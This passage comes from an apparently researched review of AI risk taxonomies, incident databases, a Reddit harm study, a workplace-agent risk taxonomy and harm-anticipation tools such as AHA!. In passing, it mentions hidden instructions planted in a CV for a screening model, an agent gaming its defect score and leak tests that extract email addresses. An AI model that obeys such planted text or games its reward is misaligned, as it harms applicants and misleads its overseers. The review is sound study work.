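| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
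| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

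The domains overlap. AI-generated propaganda, for example, is both misinformation and misuse. But the coders put each entry only in the subdomain that fit it best. They placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries. Most of the others were too vague or did not describe a risk.

### Sorting the same risks by cause

The second taxonomy began as a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for classifying how AI becomes dangerous. The team revised it in the same way until it consisted of three questions. The first is which entity's decision or action causes the risk: a human, an AI system, or something else. The second is whether the outcome is intentional, meaning an expected result of pursuing a goal, or unintentional. The third is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each question has an "other" answer, which also covers entries that are unclear or fit both options.

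The entry "a CV-screening system ranks qualified applicants lower because of their names" falls under the domain of discrimination and toxicity, and the subdomain of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. The entity is the AI system, because the ranking causes the harm. The intent is unintentional, because nobody set out to reject these applicants, and the timing is post-deployment. If the entry instead read "an employer sets the system to screen out foreign names", the domain would be the same, but the entity would be human and the intent intentional.

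A small change of wording can therefore change the code, and the coders deliberately took each framework's wording at face value. The results reflect how people write about risk more than what causes it. For unfair discrimination, the coders recorded AI systems as the cause in 71% of entries and humans in 13%, although people choose the training data and decide to launch the systems. For fraud and scams, they recorded humans as the cause in 81%. The discrimination figures fit the complaint by Berman and her colleagues that taxonomies make the technology look like the main cause of harm. Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks arise from people and AI systems together, which choosing between the two obscures.

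Across the whole database, the coders assigned 62% of risks to the period after deployment and 13% to the period before it. These figures reflect when a risk occurs, which may be later than when someone could first notice it. For example, the biased ranking counts as post-deployment, even though a name-swapping test could reveal it before launch.

The best reason to use the repository is that individual frameworks omit many risks. On average, a framework addressed 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest addressed 20. Only 7% of frameworks mentioned multi-agent risks, and 3% mentioned the welfare of AI systems. Slattery and his colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. With this checklist, developers of the CV assistant would consider at least two questions that a bias test would not address: whether recruiters will rely too heavily on the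 summaries, and whether an applicant could hide instructions to the language model in a CV.

The repository does not help a team decide which risks to address first, because it contains no estimates of likelihood or severity. A single researcher coded each entry, discussing it with colleagues where necessary. The repository team has not measured whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way, though others have included the repository in a usability test.

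### The linked database of mitigations

Some of the same researchers have built a companion database of possible responses. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, among them government guidance, academic reports and a California bill. They sorted all but 16 into four categories with 23 subcategories:

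- **Governance and oversight**, such as protection for whistleblowers and rules on when to halt a launch.
- **Technical and security measures**, such as filters on what a model produces.
- **Operational processes**, such as testing, staged release and monitoring after launch.
- **Transparency and accountability**, such as publishing test results and letting people appeal.

Two long government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations, so the number of entries in a category is a poor guide to its importance. The same term can also cover different activities. Saeri and colleagues found that documents recommending "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave, differed on who should do it and how it would reduce risk.

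The researchers tried grouping the mitigations by the risk they address, but more of them fitted a structure based on stages of development and on whether a measure targets the technology or people. Only seven of the 13 source documents explicitly linked their mitigations to risks. A user who has identified unfair discrimination as a risk therefore still has to work out which measures would reduce it. The database's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, gives examples relevant to the CV assistant, including third-party audits, limited release with checks before each expansion, and an appeal process. The team collected measures that others had proposed and did not measure how well they work.

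### Comparing the lists with recorded harms

A record of actual harms might reveal whether researchers and developers worry about the wrong things. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers describe with recorded incidents. The developers' risks come from model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The researchers' risks come from an earlier version of the MIT repository, which had 967 risks from 43 frameworks. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. In January 2025, it held 869 incidents, drawn from 4,406 media reports.

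In July 2024, 64,116 of the 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face had a section on risks. Rao's team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract each risk as a short phrase and assign it to one of the repository's seven domains. The model also assigned the incidents to these domains. It classified each item three times, and the team kept only domains assigned at least twice. For the repository's risks, the team used the labels that the MIT researchers had assigned by hand.

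| Domain | Model cards | Repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | under 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The other two domains, discrimination and system failures, made up most of the risks in the model cards (44% and 37%) and just over half of the incidents (27% and 24%).

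Rao and colleagues conclude that developers' technical worries are justified, but that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation, which depend on unpredictable human behaviour. In one incident, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The most closely related entry in the model cards was a note that a video model "outputs realistic faces". They describe researchers' attention to socioeconomic harm as forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news.

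That reading may be correct, but it applies two standards. The study treats it as a blind spot when researchers list a risk less often than it appears among incidents, and as foresight when they list it more often. The percentages alone can't establish either interpretation.

### Can incidents test foresight?

The percentages measure different things. A domain's share of the repository depends partly on how finely authors divide it. A framework that splits environmental harm into energy, water, mining and waste adds four entries, but this doesn't mean its author expects four times as many incidents. A checklist also needs to mention fraud only once for a team to consider it. By that standard researchers did well, since DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy already listed "facilitating fraud, scam, and targeted manipulation" among its anticipated risks.

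The incident data have a strong bias of their own. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, mostly from the news, and its definition of an incident requires an event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam, who worked on the database, called this definition "eventy" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) and described a backlog of submissions that did not meet it. The database is therefore more likely to capture a deepfake scam, which has a date, a victim and often a police report, than a gradual decline in the quality of jobs. An applicant whom the CV assistant rejects would probably never learn that software was involved, so she couldn't report it.

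Environmental harm is the clearest case. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which scores incidents for severity, at one point listed only one that did more than negligible direct damage to the environment. Data centres continuously use large amounts of electricity, which doesn't count as an incident. The 4% share for socioeconomic and environmental harm is therefore weak evidence of whether researchers overestimate these harms or have foreseen them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm as unavoidable even for events that are recorded.

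The model cards are a poor guide to what developers think. About 85% of those with a risk section contained no real information on risk, usually because nobody had filled in the default template. Of all the risk sections, 96% were exact copies of others. Rao's team removed the copies for its catalogue of 2,863 unique risks but included them in the comparison, which used all 37,401 mentions. If thousands of people adapt a popular model and copy its card, the card's warning about bias counts thousands of times in the comparison.

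The researchers defend the copying by saying that risks and harms also recur in the other two sources. But the incident database groups all the reports about one event into a single incident, and two frameworks that both list privacy usually have different authors who each chose to include it. It is hard to tell how much the copies matter, because the paper gives the same leading shares, 44% and 37%, for the catalogue without copies and for the comparison with them. Either the copies made almost no difference or the researchers used the same figures for both.

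Sorting risks and incidents into domains also adds some error. When Rao's team tested GPT-4o on the repository's 967 hand-labelled risks, it chose the same domain as the MIT researchers 83% of the time. It put 32 risks, about 3% of the total, under malicious use when the researchers had placed them elsewhere. Malicious use accounts for 17% of the repository's risks, which people sorted, and 22% of the incidents, which GPT-4o sorted. A similar tendency could therefore explain more than half of that gap, unless errors in the other direction cancelled it out. Rao's team replies that many of the disagreements were defensible choices between overlapping domains. That is fair, but it also means the size of each domain depends on who does the sorting. This problem would not explain the much larger gap between model cards (4%) and incidents (22%), since GPT-4o sorted both.

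A proper test of foresight would compare lists of risks written before a certain date with harms that occurred after it. This study pooled incidents from many years, some older than most of the frameworks, so researchers could have learned about a harm from the news and added it to their lists. The study does show that few developers on Hugging Face write anything specific about misuse, which is useful to know whatever the true rate of fraud.

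### Newer incident data

The comparison used incident data up to January 2025, and the database has almost doubled in size since then. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents 1,600 incidents, which a language model has sorted into the repository's domains. Simon Mylius, who developed the tool, told TIME that trends were hard to see in the original database because it mixed everything from self-driving cars to chatbots without a comprehensive structure.

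Newer figures support the view that misuse makes up a large share of reported incidents. A provisional count on the AI Incident Database's website lists 283 incidents under malicious use, 261 under system failures, 219 under discrimination, 109 under misinformation and 76 under privacy and security. In Rao's data, discrimination came first and malicious use third. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the yearly share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation grew from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving capability failures shrank. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

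The DeepMind researchers anticipated the purpose but not the main tool, because they were writing about language models. A developer who checked a voice generator only for technical faults would miss the harm people now report most often for such products.

These trends have the same weaknesses as the earlier comparison. They may partly reflect journalists' interest in deepfakes or growing use of image and voice generators. The tool's makers have done spot checks but not a complete systematic validation, and they describe the patterns as indicative. Some of the change in ranking since Rao's study may also be an artefact of sorting with a different tool.

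The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) announced a website that makes such comparisons easier to repeat by showing the risks, incidents and governance documents for each subdomain side by side. If a subdomain has many listed risks but few incidents, researchers may be worrying too much, the harm may be slow, or nobody may be reporting it. Readers would need other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

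### Harms that people describe on Reddit

One such source is what people post online about AI without being asked. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a small Gemini model to pick out about 575,000 posts that described a harm from AI or distress about one.

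They then built a taxonomy from the posts themselves, whereas best-fit synthesis starts from an existing list. The model reduced each post to a few short concepts, such as "API token leaks", and merged those that meant the same thing. It then arranged the 20,000 most common concepts into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The computing for the whole project cost about $3,500.

Some of the data are doubtful. When two researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had kept, only 70% were about harm from AI. The filter's reported recall of 97% may overstate the share of relevant posts it caught, because the figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of kept and rejected posts. In the full collection the model rejected nine posts in ten, so if even one in 50 of those rejections were wrong, it would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts. The largest category, user frustration, applies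 to 45% of the posts and includes routine complaints about subscriptions and minor annoyances.

To see what the taxonomy missed, two researchers compared it with the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. They agreed on 21 before discussing the rest. Thirteen subdomains had a full match, eight had a partial one and three had none:

| Repository domain | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
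| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The three missing subdomains are concentration of power, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. Reddit users wrote about these, but too rarely for them to form a category. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person posting. The partial matches follow a similar pattern. The Reddit taxonomy includes cyberattacks but not weapons development, and secretive platforms but not models whose reasoning nobody can interpret.

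Reddit posts and news reports both contain little about environmental harm, but this does not independently confirm that such harm is minor, because both sources depend on someone noticing a harm and connecting it to an AI system. That is difficult when the harm is a higher electricity bill or a slow shift of power towards a few companies. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so harms to other people may be missing.

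Reddit posts do add detail, but Rowe and colleagues overstate the gap when they say that the repository's taxonomy lacks four harms: unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, the use of people's data for training without their consent, the extra work that employees face when managers adopt AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. They compared their categories with the names and descriptions of the subdomains, not with the 1,725 entries beneath them. Even so, they match the gig-work and consent categories to existing subdomains, along with the vendor hype category, which includes many of the workplace complaints. Of the four harms, only grief over a discontinued companion has no counterpart.

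The extra detail can still improve a test. "Unfair discrimination" in the repository would prompt the CV assistant's maker to compare groups of applicants. The Reddit category for hiring includes complaints about automated video interviews that don't accommodate disabilities and about employers who don't reveal how the software judges people. Each complaint suggests something specific to check before launch.

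About 8,500 posts expressed grief over an AI companion. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The posts appeared within days, much faster than researchers could revise a taxonomy, but too late for the affected users. A company planning to replace a companion chatbot can now treat the replacement as a hazard. Rowe and colleagues point to measures such as giving users advance notice, phasing the old model out gradually and letting people keep a copy of their conversations.

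## A taxonomy of workplace agent risks, and how it was tested

Incident databases and Reddit posts can reveal a harm only after someone has noticed it. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, looked for harms in advance by using a language model to generate possible risks for thousands of job tasks. The researchers, most of them at King's College London or Nokia Bell Labs, focused on AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps with some independence. The CV assistant would become an agent if it also emailed the rejections and booked the interviews. The team sorted the risks into a taxonomy, then asked workers to try it alongside the MIT repository's domains and one other taxonomy.

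### Scenarios for 2,078 job tasks

The team used an existing selection of 2,078 computer-based tasks from O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in hundreds of occupations. The tasks came from 209 jobs in 20 industries. The team gave each task to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it for up to five risks.

The prompt followed the three levels that Weidinger and her colleagues had proposed, but in more detail. At the capability level, the model had to account for the agent, its goals, its environment and how they interact. For example, a quality-control agent that scores points for finding defects could mark every item as defective and halt production. The prompt also listed five kinds of human interaction, such as managers judging their staff by targets that an AI system has set. The model wrote 8,356 scenarios, about four per task. It rated the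 severity of each from minimal to critical and noted whether the agent would replace the worker (automation) or assist them (augmentation).

The team then recruited 45 workers from ten of the jobs. Each worker rated ten scenarios about their own job on several five-point scales. The averages were 4.03 for plausibility, 3.94 for connection to the task and about 3 for originality. The paper reports these as 450 scenarios, but workers in the same job rated the same ten, so they covered 100 different scenarios, just over 1% of the total.

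A Google model, gemini-3-flash, rated all 8,356 scenarios and gave them an average of 4.81 for plausibility. As a check, a third model re-rated 370 of them. The two models' plausibility ratings were both positive, both neutral or both negative in 98.9% of cases. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because two models that rate nearly everything as plausible will nearly always agree. Ratings can weed out absurd scenarios, but they cannot reveal risks missing from the scenarios the first model generated.

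### Fifteen categories

To ground the taxonomy in real events, the team added 233 cases: 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study in which researchers tried to make working agents misbehave. It then extended an existing taxonomy, much as the MIT team had done. The starting point came from Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, who had sorted 499 incidents involving generative AI into 12 categories of harm. The model that had written the scenarios also matched them to these categories, while people matched the real cases. The researchers looked for themes among whatever did not fit and added categories for them. They ended up with 15 categories and 44 subcategories in four groups:

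| Group | Categories, with their share of the 8,356 generated scenarios | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution | Erroneous actions (30.6%), defective outputs (8.0%), discriminatory outcomes (4.2%), manipulative behaviour (0.1%) | 43% |
| Human | Capability erosion (21.3%), physical risks (5.6%), psychological and social risks (4.1%), employment displacement (1.0%) | 32% |
| Organisational | Operational failures (8.9%), reputational risks (6.2%), financial losses (5.8%), strategic failures (3.5%) | 24% |
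| Societal | Societal functioning (0.4%), environment and ecosystems (0.4%), geopolitical and security risks (none) | 1% |

Capability erosion includes workers losing skills, but most of the scenarios describe people who stop checking what the agent produces. A recruiter who has relied on an agent's CV summaries for a year might no longer notice errors in them. In 97% of the capability erosion scenarios, the agent assists a worker, so keeping a human involved does not remove the risk and may create it.

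Incident databases contain little about such harms because they record single events, whereas a language model can generate scenarios in which damage builds up over months or years. The maker of the CV assistant could also base a test on these scenarios by planting errors in the summaries during a long trial and checking whether recruiters catch fewer of them as the weeks pass.

The percentages measure only what gpt-4o-mini wrote. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often the risks occur, and say the choice of tasks, prompt and model may have affected them. Yet they also conclude from the same figures that most workplace agent risks arise from how agents and people work together. A model with five kinds of human interaction on its checklist will write many scenarios about human interaction, so this conclusion needs other evidence.

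### What prompts about single tasks leave out

Only 34 scenarios (0.4%) concerned the functioning of society, and another 30 concerned the environment. The model generated none that fit the geopolitical category, which exists only because of the real incidents. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the 0.4% to asking about one task at a time, and note that seven of ten other frameworks fully cover risks to society.

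The CV assistant shows why this happens. A model that considers one recruiter reading one pile of CVs may well identify the risk that the agent overlooks a qualified applicant, but it is unlikely to identify the risk that forty employers all turn away the same people. Job losses across a profession are equally hard to spot when looking at a single workplace, and they made up only 1% of the scenarios.

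Although few of the scenarios concern societal functioning, the model rated 68% of them as critical, compared with 3% of those about erroneous actions. Someone assessing societal impact could use the same method with a different question, such as what would happen if every hospital in a region used the same agent. As it stands, the taxonomy is more useful to employers, since about a quarter of the scenarios describe damage to the organisation that uses the agent, such as lost money or a bad reputation.

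### Whether the categories are distinct

The team tested for overlap by comparing the wording of the definitions. One measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two definitions share by the number of different words across the two. Two six-word definitions with two words in common would score 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. The 44 subcategories form 946 pairs, and 99.9% of them, all but about one, scored below the team's limit of 0.30. Another measure, which gives more weight to distinctive words, produced an average similarity of 0.01 between categories on a scale from 0 to 1.

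Definitions can also use different words for the same idea, such as "deskilling" and "skill erosion". To catch this, the researchers used a small language model that maps texts with similar meanings to nearby points. The average similarity in meaning was 0.24, again fairly low.

These results rule out a taxonomy full of near-duplicates. But an average over 105 pairs of categories could hide two or three pairs that people confuse, and categories with different definitions can still apply to the same case. The nursing diploma from Manila, which fell under several of Google's categories, also falls under more than one here. A screening agent that misreads the diploma commits an erroneous action, and the applicant's rejection may be a discriminatory outcome.

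The overlap arises because some categories describe what the agent does wrong and others describe the consequences. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) criticises most AI risk taxonomies for mixing harms with the ways they come about and their underlying causes. An evaluator needs to tell these apart to know which harm to measure and which cause needs fixing. Comparing the wording of definitions cannot detect this problem.

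### Whether they cover what other frameworks miss

La Malfa and colleagues next rated how well ten other frameworks, including Google's and MIT's, covered each of their 15 categories: fully, partly or not at all. Nine fully covered discriminatory outcomes, but none fully covered operational or strategic failures, and most left them out. Only two fully covered manipulation by an agent, as opposed to people using AI to manipulate others.

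The gap around manipulation matters to anyone who deploys agents. Google's taxonomy lacks the organisational categories partly because it has a different purpose. It covers effects on people and society, so there is little reason to include a company's disrupted workflow.

The comparison also starts from the team's own categories, so it can reveal gaps in other frameworks but not in the new one. The method came from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy*, whose comparison table has the same limitation and so shows the paper's own taxonomy covering every type of harm.

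Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked in the opposite direction, looking in their own taxonomy for each of 12 generative AI risks listed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. They found that it covered seven directly and four partially, but did not cover intellectual property. This result is more useful to a buyer because it shows which risks to look for elsewhere.

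### Whether workers could use them

For the usability test, the team recruited 26 people who worked in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare or finance and used AI every day. Each participant sorted five scenarios that had not been used to build the new taxonomy, classifying every scenario under the new taxonomy, Li and colleagues' taxonomy and MIT's. The taxonomies had neutral names and appeared in random order. Participants could answer "no good fit", and they rated how easy each taxonomy was to use from 1 to 7.

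Over 130 classifications, the new taxonomy averaged 5.75 for ease, and Li and colleagues' taxonomy averaged 5.46. In direct comparisons, the new one won 54 times, lost 30 times and tied 46 times. The paper reports this as a preference in 64% of comparisons that had a winner. Counting ties, the new taxonomy won 42%. All three taxonomies had similar rates of successful classification: 97.7% for the new one, 96.9% for MIT's and 96.2% for Li and colleagues', a difference of at most two classifications out of 130.

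The difference in ease is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was statistically significant (p = 0.027), meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about three times in 100 if the taxonomies were equally easy. But that calculation treats the 130 ratings as independent. Each worker supplied five, and someone who finds a taxonomy easy on one scenario will probably find it easy on the next. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the differences reported by the same worker would raise the p-value to about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

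The scenarios also suited the new taxonomy, since all of them concerned an agent at work and some came from the language model whose output had shaped the categories. Li and colleagues had built their taxonomy from news about deepfakes, scams and invented legal citations, much of which has little to do with office tasks. The test supports the modest claim that people find workplace risks slightly easier to sort with a taxonomy made for workplaces.

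With the MIT taxonomy, 52% of the classifications went into one domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". A family doctor who considered a case of wrongly prescribed medication said this taxonomy emphasised the technical failure and not the danger to patients. A hospital that tracked its agents' mistakes using only the seven domains could therefore put half of them in the same domain. The repository's subdomains would separate some of these mistakes, but many would probably still fall under the same one, "lack of capability or robustness". The new taxonomy has a milder form of the same problem, since two of its 15 categories contain 52% of the generated scenarios.

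La Malfa and colleagues left the MIT taxonomy out of the direct comparison because a catch-all category makes sorting look easy. That is reasonable, but the main text also gives no average ease score for the MIT taxonomy, so readers can't check the abstract's claim that workers found the new taxonomy easier than both of the others.

### Finding a category and agreeing on it

Suppose two workers classify the case of the agent that misread the diploma. One quickly chooses "erroneous actions" and the other just as quickly chooses "discriminatory outcomes". Both rate the taxonomy 6 out of 7 for ease, and both count as successes even though they disagree about which risk the case shows.

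*Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) lists seven qualities of a good taxonomy, including reliability, or agreement between raters. The main text of the workplace study doesn't report a measurement of this agreement. Measuring it would have taken little extra work, because the same 130 classifications could have covered 26 scenarios, each sorted by five people.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* measured agreement between annotators while the taxonomy was being developed. The developers were volunteers from AIAAIC, a project that keeps a public record of AI incidents and controversies. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, they made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. For each incident, their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa that can handle more than two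 raters, and drew a diagram of what each person had chosen. The group discussed the incidents on which people differed and rewrote definitions from week to week.

This is a good way to find out which definitions confuse people, which comparing word lists would not have shown. The paper uses rising agreement as its measure of progress but does not publish the scores, and it acknowledges that nobody outside the group had yet tested the taxonomy. Agreement among people who meet every fortnight could rise because they learn how their colleagues think, even if the definitions do not improve.

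The AIAAIC taxonomy also lets annotators record several harms for one incident, which suits the diploma case better than making them choose one. It has nine types of harm, divided into 69 more specific ones, and deliberately includes some related harms under two types. For instance, it lists damage to one person's health as a physical harm and damage to public health as a societal harm.

Several other teams have published their scores. They used different statistics and different kinds of cases, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

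| What the taxonomy classifies | Who sorted what | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to children | Two researchers, 150 incidents | 0.73 for harms, 0.67 for what failed |
| Security risks of AI agents | 20 volunteers, mostly specialists, 11 scenarios | 0.90 for how a risk enters, 0.72 for its effects |
| AI security incidents | Three of the taxonomy's authors, five incidents | 0.71 on average |
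| Responses to AI incidents | Two annotators | 0.66 overall, 0.17 for one subcategory |

The figures for children come from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 1,331 incidents into categories adapted partly from Google's taxonomy. The team measured agreement between its two researchers before they discussed their differences. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones, so the team treats its findings about what failed as provisional. The researchers disagreed most where the boundary between categories is debatable, such as between improper and malicious use. Li and colleagues instead discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. This makes the dataset tidier, but the final labels don't show how often the coders disagreed at first.

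The specialists in *EvoRiskBench* (2026) agreed more closely, probably in part because the researchers chose representative scenarios rather than messy news reports. Even so, the specialists agreed less about a security problem's effects than about where it entered the system. The three authors who tested the taxonomy in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) also disagreed most about harm. CSET's annotators had the same trouble. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, detailed questions reduced the variation between them but did not remove it, partly because people bring their own culture and experience to the task.

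A good overall agreement score can also hide a category that annotators apply inconsistently. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), the two annotators agreed reasonably well overall, but their agreement was only 0.17 on whether a response involved protections against conflicts of interest. A language model agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. That isn't a good reason to let a model do all the sorting, because a model falling between two people's interpretations doesn't show which interpretation is right.

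A taxonomy's use determines how consistently people need to apply it. Overlapping categories do little harm in a checklist, but a regulator that counts incidents by category needs people to sort them the same way. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask whether categories can be complete and free of overlap without becoming too coarse to be informative. The MIT result illustrates this difficulty, because people who put half of all risks under system failures will often agree with each other but learn little from the classification.

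Rough labels may be good enough for some purposes. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) used AIAAIC annotations to rank types of harm by how severely they affect different groups, and put political and economic harm first. They report that the ranking stayed stable when they added noise to the annotations. The ranking depends more on whether harm to the general public is judged worse than harm to, say, workers, which no annotator can settle.

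### A taxonomy drawn from audits

Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, judges its taxonomy by whether an auditor can turn a named risk into a test and a grade. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say the taxonomy grew out of work on more than 50 systems in 12 sectors, including healthcare, policing and recruitment. It has 10 categories and 70 subcategories. Eticas arrived at that number by splitting any risk that takes two different methods to assess and merging risks that auditors would always test together.

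The maker of a CV-screening tool would start with bias, privacy, governance and transparency. Under bias, the taxonomy separates unequal outcomes, demeaning portrayals, and bias that grows over time. Because these are not grouped under a single heading such as "discrimination", the maker can see that it needs statistics on applicants to check for unequal outcomes, readers to check the summaries for demeaning portrayals, and months of monitoring to see whether bias grows.

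The paper follows one risk, the leaking of personal data, from test to grade. The test places email addresses in the text that a model is working on, then tries to get the model to reveal them. GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, revealed them in 0% of trials when it had seen no example of a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The worst severity sets the grade, which is E, the lowest. Averaging the three rates would give 45% and hide how sharply leaks increase after a single example.

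The thresholds are a matter of judgement. A leak rate of 60% gets the top severity rating if a user supplied the data, but 30% is enough if the model memorised the data in training, because the person concerned may not know that the model has it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the thresholds a first attempt. They report no test of whether two auditors would choose the same thresholds or give the same system the same grade.

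The example shows that the procedure can work, though the evidence is limited. The leak rates come from an existing public benchmark and an old model, and the company has run the full procedure in only two of its ten categories. It discloses its commercial interest but keeps most of its test designs and thresholds private. IBM's open-source risk tools already include the taxonomy, but the paper does not describe any client that changed or delayed a system because of a grade.

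## AHA! and other tools that use language models to list possible harms

A taxonomy can remind the maker of the CV assistant to consider lost opportunities, but someone still has to work out who would lose which opportunities. Several research teams have built tools that give part of this work to a language model. An early one was *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", from a team at Microsoft Research and three American universities.

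### Crossing stakeholders with errors

AHA! starts from a short description of a planned system, such as software that scans CVs and predicts who suits a job. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, suggests stakeholders, and the user chooses which kinds of error to consider. The tool arranges these in a grid with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each kind of error. The grid is called an ethical matrix, a format ethicists first used to think about biotechnology in food production.

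For every cell, AHA! writes a short story addressed to "you". In one story, the reader might be a qualified applicant whom the software has judged unqualified. Each story ends with the words "you may be harmed because", and a crowd worker or GPT-3 completes the sentence. The team chose the second person after noticing in trials that crowd workers engaged more deeply with it.

Here is a small grid for the CV assistant, with invented answers.

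| Stakeholder | Rejects a qualified applicant | Recommends an unqualified applicant | Keeps rejecting nurses who trained abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Misses an interview and the pay that would have followed | Gets a job she cannot do and loses it within weeks | Gives up nursing for work below her training |
| Other applicants | None obvious, since one of them gets the place | Lose an interview to someone less able | Leave their foreign training off their CVs |
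| The recruiter | Fills the post with a weaker candidate | Takes the blame for a bad hire | Has to answer a discrimination complaint |
| The applicant's family | Lives on one income for longer | Moves house for a job that soon ends | Sees relatives abroad drop their plans to follow |

The right-hand column is the most useful for finding societal impacts, and a bias test would not have suggested most of its entries. A weakness of the method is that AHA! would list a harm even in the cell where none is obvious, because every story starts from the premise that the reader suffers some harm.

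The full grid for hiring was much larger, with 176 cells covering 11 stakeholders and 16 columns. The columns came from varying four things, each with two settings: whether the software wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects, whether it errs once or repeatedly, whether the error is egregious, and whether the story names a type of harm such as financial strain.

### What crowd workers and GPT-3 wrote

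Buçinca and colleagues tried AHA! on five scenarios: hiring, loans, content moderation, disease diagnosis, and software that scans employees' emails for toxic language and alerts their managers. In the summer of 2022, they collected answers from 98 crowd workers in North America, after rejecting about 40% of responses as spam or careless work. They also gave the stories to the davinci version of GPT-3. The workers and the model produced 4,113 answers in total. The researchers judged only 7% of these meaningless, and most of those came from people.

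The harms varied sensibly with the scenario. For hiring and loans, the answers mostly described lost jobs and money, while for the email scanner they more often described legal trouble and damaged reputations. The harms also depended on the type of error, at least in some scenarios. For moderation software, the answers more often described demeaning or stereotyped content when the software missed a toxic post, and lost opportunities when it wrongly removed a post.

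However, the mix of harms from repeated errors did not differ significantly from the mix from single errors. The researchers suspect that their wording was too subtle, because the story in the moderation scenario only changed from "a post" to "posts". This is a serious gap for anyone assessing societal impact, since the repeated-error columns should reveal small harms that add up. A better story would make the repetition explicit, for example by saying that the software has rejected nurses like you at forty hospitals.

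GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost resources and well-being, while the crowd wrote more about reputations, legal trouble and stereotypes. In the hiring scenario, the crowd found an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3 found 10.9, and the two together found 13.6. Buçinca and colleagues take this as a reason to use both. But the combined list had about twice as many answers as either list alone, and adding answers can never reduce the number of kinds of harm. A fairer test would have compared the combined list with an equally long list from one source.

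The team then interviewed nine responsible AI specialists, seven from a large technology company and two from universities. Each brainstormed harms for a scenario before browsing those AHA! had listed. All nine pointed to plausible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the content moderators, whose job is stressful. Another said people easily overlook the other applicants for a job.

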